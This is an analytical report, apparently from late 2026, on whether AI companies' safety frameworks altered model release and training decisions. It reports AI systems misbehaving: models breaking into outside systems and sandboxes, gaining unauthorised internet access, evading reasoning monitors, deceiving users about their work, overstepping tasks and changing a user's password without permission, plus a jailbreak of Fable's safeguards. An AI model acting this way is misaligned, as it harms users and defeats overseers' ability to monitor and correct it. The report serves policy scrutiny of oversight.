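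In its original filing of 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might recognise a significant acceleration only after it had happened. In its 2 November amendment, it admitted that this had already occurred and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In its 10 November amendment, it wrote that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based the decision on its overall pace of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what current models had shown. It also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

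The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 is dated 9 November, one day before that last amendment. In it, Anthropic wrote that it did not think Mythos 5.2 had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The model did not seem close to replacing the company's research staff.

Both statements can be true because the card covers one released model, while the prospectus covers the pace Anthropic expects across its models, including unfinished ones. The policy allows for this because it counts a doubling the company expects as well as one it has observed.

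It is reasonable to count forecasts because, as Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus, much of the evidence about acceleration comes from "lagging indicators". By the time benchmark scores show that progress has doubled, the research behind them is finished, and safeguards meant to be ready for a doubling would arrive late.

Outsiders cannot check a forecast they have not seen. METR saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model, but the redactions prevented it from reporting them. In the filing, Anthropic does not identify the future models or state how much acceleration it expects from them or when. Two days after the filing, Zinner also found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

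Investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, which gives a company reason to disclose a risk promptly. The company also has reason to report faster research, because it may persuade investors to buy the shares. Neither incentive shows whether the determination was right, and the public would learn more from the forecasts than from the filing.

### What the policy requires now

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop training or withhold a model, because in February the company dropped most of its pledge to pause. The policy instead lists projects that Anthropic plans to have in place, including its "eyes on everything" goal for monitoring its own AI development and internal safeguard testing that surpasses its public reward programmes. Anthropic also plans ambitious security research and systematic checks of whether its models behave as intended, using adversarial tests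 and studies of their internal workings.

The testing goal looks closest to completion, since Anthropic has already met a version of it for biological and chemical weapons. Monitoring had further to go, because in August it still covered some internal traffic thinly or not at all. The prospectus warns that Anthropic "may lose visibility across certain processes" as AI does more of its work.

The determination could also make the policy's two conditional duties to delay relevant, since one covers a model that Anthropic will soon have. But that duty requires clear evidence that no competitor is close, and OpenAI claims strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The other requires strong evidence about competitors' safety. Without either kind of evidence, Anthropic can rely on its own judgement.

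The duty to publish, within 30 days, an analysis of an unusually risky internal model may not apply either. Anthropic based its determination on its overall pace and on future models, so it could argue that no existing model had triggered the duty.

### Responses and changes since

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He said AI was speeding up the company's research, but it was hard to know exactly how much. He promised, in the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, a report within weeks on the speed of progress and Anthropic's position under its policy, along with new safety and security measures. Anthropic said in the amendment of 10 November that it was still assessing the data and "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

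Mowshowitz supported a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and said legislators should read METR's full report of about 100 pages. The doubling did not surprise him, since the companies had been describing such a trend themselves, but others had expected far less. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better.

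On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warned that abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. If public tests become less informative, outsiders will depend even more on the internal data that Anthropic redacted.

Anthropic kept developing and releasing models as it approached the threshold. It finished training Model 4 in September or October, after its chief executive had called for a slower pace, and released Mythos 5.2 around the time of the determination. The largest reported change, a pause in general release of new advanced models, became public on 30 November, less than three weeks after the determination. The pause fits the concern behind the threshold, but the policy's plans for the threshold did not require it.

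## Have the frameworks changed release decisions?

A developer that postpones a launch after a bad test result may be following its framework. It may also be reacting to an incident, waiting for more computing power or obeying a government order, and it can describe any of these as caution. A framework constrains a company only if the company does something it would not otherwise have done. Nobody can rerun 2026 without the frameworks, so outsiders have to judge from the circumstances of each decision. Four questions help:

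1. Did a finding under the framework come before the decision?
2. Did the decision cost the company sales, time or computing power?
3. Could an incident, publicity, a computing shortage or government pressure explain it instead?
4. What changed: the date, the audience, the safeguards or nothing?

Other explanations for release decisions are hard to rule out because several incidents, investigations and framework findings happened within a few weeks of each other in the summer of 2026.

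### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. It first sold the public a model of that class, Fable 5, nine weeks later. The Future of Life Institute reports that Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in almost every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks for them without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50 a run.

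Anthropic gave up nine weeks of public sales, but its Responsible Scaling Policy could not have required this limit because the policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. The policy may have helped indirectly by getting Anthropic into the habit of testing for dangerous abilities before a launch.

Concern about misuse is more likely than a shortage of computing power to be the main reason Anthropic started with a few customers, even though no clause in the policy required it to act on that concern. When Anthropic launched the public version in June, it added cyber classifiers, and it still vets anyone who wants the model without them. A shortage of computing power could also have contributed to the limited first release, but it would not have given Anthropic a reason to add the classifiers or vet customers.

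### The government order on Claude Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department barred the company from giving any foreign national access to either model. According to Fortune (2026), the ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known use of its kind of US export-control powers.

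The government's letter gave no details of its security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers. The researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

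Anthropic disputed that this was dangerous. In its own tests, weaker models such as GPT-5.5 found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same code. It argued that if the government withdrew models over such narrow jailbreaks, new releases would essentially stop across the industry.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. It has since released two newer versions of Fable to the public. The Future of Life Institute reports that similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model.

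Anthropic lost 19 days of sales and changed Fable's safeguards because of a government order suspending the model, though its own process had approved the launch. There was no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before a model comes off the market. Anthropic has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score jailbreaks on how much ability they unlock, how many tasks they work for, how easily someone could turn them into an attack and how hard they are to find.

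### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra comes much closer to what a framework is meant to achieve. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded it could not rule out that Astra had reached its critical level for cyberattacks. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

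In further tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks. Based on these results, OpenAI declared on 1 September that Astra had met the threshold. It said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 27 days after its first announcement. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features.

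After the finding, OpenAI delayed the release and changed its audience and safeguards. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also added decoys to the hardest tasks from the test that had led to the Hugging Face attack. Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did.

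But OpenAI was also recovering from the attack. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the attack and the Astra finding as reasons for slowing down. Some measures clearly resulted from the finding, such as the requirement to monitor Astra whenever it uses tools, but it is harder to say how much of the delay did. OpenAI gave no original launch date in these announcements, and it might have held back such a capable hacking model that summer even without a framework.

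OpenAI also released Astra with a known weakness in the monitoring of its written reasoning, one of the protections against the model acting without permission. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, reported that Astra was better than Sol at controlling that reasoning and less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI said that most of this evidence came from tests that had instructed the model to hide, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. The framework left OpenAI to decide whether these results were good enough.

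### The promise to halt development

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also contains a stronger promise, that OpenAI will "halt further development" of a critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards and security standards (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …*).

In July, several policy advocates argued that the models behind the Hugging Face attack had already reached that level. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, asked whether OpenAI disputed this and whether it would meet the critical standard before continuing. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, the watchdog group, thought the models passed the threshold on a plain reading of the policy, but acknowledged that OpenAI could dispute this because one version of the test requires attacks on flaws "of all severity levels".

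OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models were critical, saying only that a review was under way. In August, it wrote that it had rated Sol as high. AISI's later tests support that rating, since Sol failed every attempt to break into a hardened network that both Astra models breached. The other model in the attack, a research model, was more capable than Sol and has never been public. OpenAI later called Astra the first model it had designated as critical, so it evidently never gave the research model that rating. OpenAI has stopped work with the research model, and outsiders can't test it.

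Even with Astra, OpenAI paused only the work that fell short of its new rules and continued the rest. It could argue that it met the promise by setting stricter standards as soon as it made the finding. On that reading, a company can satisfy the clause without pausing any development, provided its new rules are ready in time.

### Pauses in training

Most of the training pauses followed incidents. Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models on research computers for any task in which they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August and some smaller experiments for longer. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power for investigating the attack had probably cost between $4 million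 and $15 million. OpenAI has not published the full cost, which would include the delayed research.

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their own test environments, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression program.

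Training resumed on 1 October, less than a month after the incident, but OpenAI did not announce this until 23 October. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research published a summary of their summer work at the company. One weakness they had found could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The evaluators had not checked OpenAI's fixes, so outsiders largely had to trust the company that resuming training was safe.

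Anthropic reacted similarly when it discovered that its models had broken into three organisations' systems. It stopped its cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Both companies lost research time, but no threshold triggered the pauses. The pauses are better evidence that companies respond to embarrassing failures than that frameworks prevent such failures.

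Anthropic's pause in general releases of new advanced models, which Eadicicco reported on 30 November, is harder to classify. The policy did not require the pause, but the finding on AI-accelerated research that Anthropic had given investors 20 days earlier may have influenced it. Amodei had also been calling for a slower pace since September, so he might have paused releases without that finding.

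### The cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October and build it into ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, but said on 28 September that it had shelved the release. Rai (2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*) reports that the model deceived users more than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done or went beyond its authorised task without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point. Moon (2026, *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*) cites a similar account in The New York Times.

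OpenAI's decision to give up a planned product because of its own test results is one of the best examples of restraint, but its connection to the Preparedness Framework is indirect. The framework's thresholds concern what a model can do, and GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of how it behaved. However, OpenAI had written on 1 September that a model with critical cyber abilities needs "a very high standard for alignment", because it could cause harm even without a malicious user. If GPT-6.1 Astra was as capable as its predecessor, which seems likely, that requirement would have applied to it too.

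Jain did not give a score the model had to reach, so an outsider could not have predicted the decision. OpenAI was also under unusual pressure. It had just paused training, and Altman had publicly agreed that the industry should slow down. The effect on customers was fairly short-lived, since OpenAI was offering them GPT-6.2 Astra by the end of November.

### Meta's Muse

Muse is an AI agent that operates apps for its user. By about April 2026, Meta had a version it could have released, but in tests with employees the agent had occasionally disobeyed commands or led people to buy from fraudulent websites. The company spent several more months on safety.

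The Indian Express' *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s decision to pull the trigger on Meta’s AI agent* reports that while Meta's agent, Muse, was delayed, a rival agent from Instinct, a startup with 14 employees, was becoming popular in August. According to three unnamed people, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, feared falling behind and told two senior executives that Muse was ready despite the risks. In a recent test, Muse had changed a user's password without permission. Meta released it on 8 September.

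A Meta spokesperson denied that pressure from Instinct had led Zuckerberg to push for the release, and said the company had delayed Muse "to make sure we got this right". Meta did lose time in a new market by waiting. But a stolen shopping payment or a changed password is far less severe than the catastrophes in Meta's framework, so the delay looks more like ordinary product testing than an application of the framework. If the account of the August meeting is right, competition also led Meta to end the delay when it did.

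A week after Muse launched, Zuckerberg cited its delay as an example of responsible development, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He argued that every company could set its own safe pace and had an incentive to do so. Muse soon had 1.8 million daily users. It has given a user's address to a seller and read private text messages, both without permission. Forlini (2026) wrote in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier* that Meta's models had reached the frontier by mid-October, and thought this ended any hope of an industry-wide slowdown.

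### Releases that went ahead

A framework can work without stopping a release, as Google's preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro showed in March 2025. Google reported that the model had passed an early-warning level for cyberattacks. Newman and colleagues quote Google as saying that a revised model might reach the full threshold within the next few months, and that Google had sped up its work on safeguards. Google did not visibly delay or restrict the model, but an early warning is supposed to leave time to prepare.

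Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make weapons. It added the safeguards after this finding, even though they cost money and inconvenienced some users, and no incident or government order explains them. This is probably the clearest case of a framework changing a release, though the model still went on general sale.

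Other evidence that year, such as the outside tests of GPT-5, came too late to affect a decision, and some, such as outside tests of Meta's Llama 4, never appeared.

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 was about which safeguards OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI wrote in the model's system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the framework's high level for cyberattacks, but was treating the model as if it had, as a precaution. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI added monitoring and limited advanced uses to trusted customers. OpenAI did not add the protections against misaligned behaviour that the Midas Project believed the framework also required.

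Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI's launch system card gave its narrower interpretation, based on whether a model can work alone for long periods. OpenAI had no definitive test of that ability, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks independently. Calvin thought the original wording was clear and said OpenAI should have followed its plan or updated it before the release.

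The framework led OpenAI to add cyber safeguards, but on launch day it resolved the disputed requirement in its own favour. After the July attack, Johnston pointed out that OpenAI's newer models had worked alone for days, and asked where the missing protections were.

Anthropic also revised its threshold for novel biological weapons in May 2026, shortly before launching Mythos 5, and called the change a clarification. The next month, it found that Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold. It added safeguards to the model anyway, so the revision may have had little effect on what users received. But an outsider relying on the old text might have expected a different finding.

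### The cases compared

| Decision | Framework finding first? | Cost to the company | Other likely causes | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro preview, March 2025 | Yes, an early warning | Faster work on safeguards | None needed | Nothing visible to users |
| Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Yes, could not rule out the threshold | Extra safeguards | None obvious | Safeguards |
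| OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Yes, treated as high | Monitoring and limits on some uses | None obvious | Cyber safeguards, but not the disputed protections |
| Anthropic limits Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | No cyber threshold existed | Nine weeks of public sales | Concern about misuse; possibly limited computing power | Audience |
| Anthropic releases Mythos 5 after revising a threshold, June 2026 | Yes, judged below the revised threshold | Extra safeguards | Doubts about the finding | Safeguards |
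| Anthropic suspends Fable 5, June 2026 | No | 19 days of sales | Government order | Availability, then safeguards |
| OpenAI pauses training, July to August 2026 | Partly | Delayed research | Hugging Face attack | Training dates and security |
| Anthropic pauses training environments, summer 2026 | No | Several weeks of some training | Break-ins during its own tests | Training dates and security |
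| OpenAI delays GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026 | Yes, could not rule out critical | Delay and monitoring | Hugging Face attack | Date, audience and safeguards |
| Meta delays Muse, until September 2026 | No | Several months | Product faults; a competitor may have ended the delay | Date |
| OpenAI pauses training again, September 2026 | No | Less than a month of training | A model gained internet access | Training dates and security |
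| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Behaviour tests, no new capability threshold | A planned product | Recent incidents and public pressure | Launch cancelled |
| Anthropic pauses general releases, reported November 2026 | Yes, but it did not require a pause | Delayed products | Amodei's wish for a slower pace | Date |

When a finding made before release triggered a framework's requirements, companies mostly added safeguards and then released the model. GPT-6 Astra is the only one of these launches in which such a finding clearly contributed to a delay. The longer interruptions and the one cancellation mostly had other causes or went beyond what the frameworks required.

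This pattern is partly to be expected, because most frameworks call for adequate safeguards and require a halt only if the company can't provide them. A framework could therefore work well without ever stopping a launch, as long as it led the company to add safeguards it would not otherwise have added, and those safeguards were adequate. The cases offer some evidence that frameworks lead to new safeguards, but they cannot show whether those safeguards are adequate, since the companies made that judgement themselves.

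### Grading companies on what they do

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* comes fairly close to a systematic study, which could look for patterns that are hard to see in a dozen cases. For the July 2026 edition, researchers gathered public documents, test results and company survey answers up to 3 June, and sorted them into 37 indicators in six areas. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey. Seven outside experts graded each area, and the institute averaged their scores on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

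| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

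The risk assessment grades are the most relevant here because the institute based them on tests companies had run, not on what they had promised. xAI did better on its framework than on its testing. The panel found no procedure at xAI linking a crossed threshold to a deployment decision, which made its thresholds "effectively non-binding". The institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

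However, the grades do not measure compliance directly. The experts chose their own weights and considered much more than framework promises, including user privacy and military work. The institute also counts whether a company endorsed a public statement on superintelligence. One of the seven panellists, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, whose general counsel had accused OpenAI of breaking its framework. Averaging limits her influence, but a company could reasonably object to her role. The evidence also predates nearly all of the summer's pauses and delays.

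A direct study would list every promise a company had made, record which version of its framework was in force at the time, and check whether the company kept each promise. Anthropic did something like this when it reviewed its first year under its framework and admitted several lapses. But a company that reviews itself decides what to look for, and outsiders would need internal records to check promises about training and internal use.

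### Decisions outsiders never see

The cases above are a biased sample because they all became public. A developer may drop a model after a bad test, retrain it or hold it for another month before anyone outside knows that it exists. For example, a safety review might stop three of a company's ten models early and approve the other seven unchanged. Outsiders would see only the seven releases and might conclude that the review does nothing. A second company that stopped none of its models, but described one launch delay caused by engineering problems as a safety delay, would look more careful.

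AI companies appear to make some release decisions out of public view. OpenAI wrote in September that it had introduced an alignment test that can block Astra and similar models before its staff use them. A model that failed would probably never appear in a system card. Anthropic had several unreleased models by October, and outsiders learned about them only through its risk report and METR's study. Anthropic may have held some back for safety reasons, while others may have been unfinished or too expensive to sell.

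The decisions companies announce are biased the other way. When a company says a model is too dangerous to release widely, it also tells customers and investors that the model is very powerful. Zuckerberg used Muse's delay to argue that companies could be trusted to set their own pace. OpenAI described Astra as its first critical model and the most capable it had broadly deployed. These statements may be sincere, but a company gains more from announcing restraint than from admitting that it considered a delay and decided against it.

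Developers could reduce both biases by giving an outside body their planned release dates and conditions in advance, then explaining every later change. Embedded evaluators could do some of this now. METR, for example, could report how many models Anthropic considered releasing in a year, how many it delayed or dropped, and how often a framework finding was the reason, without revealing how any of the models worked.
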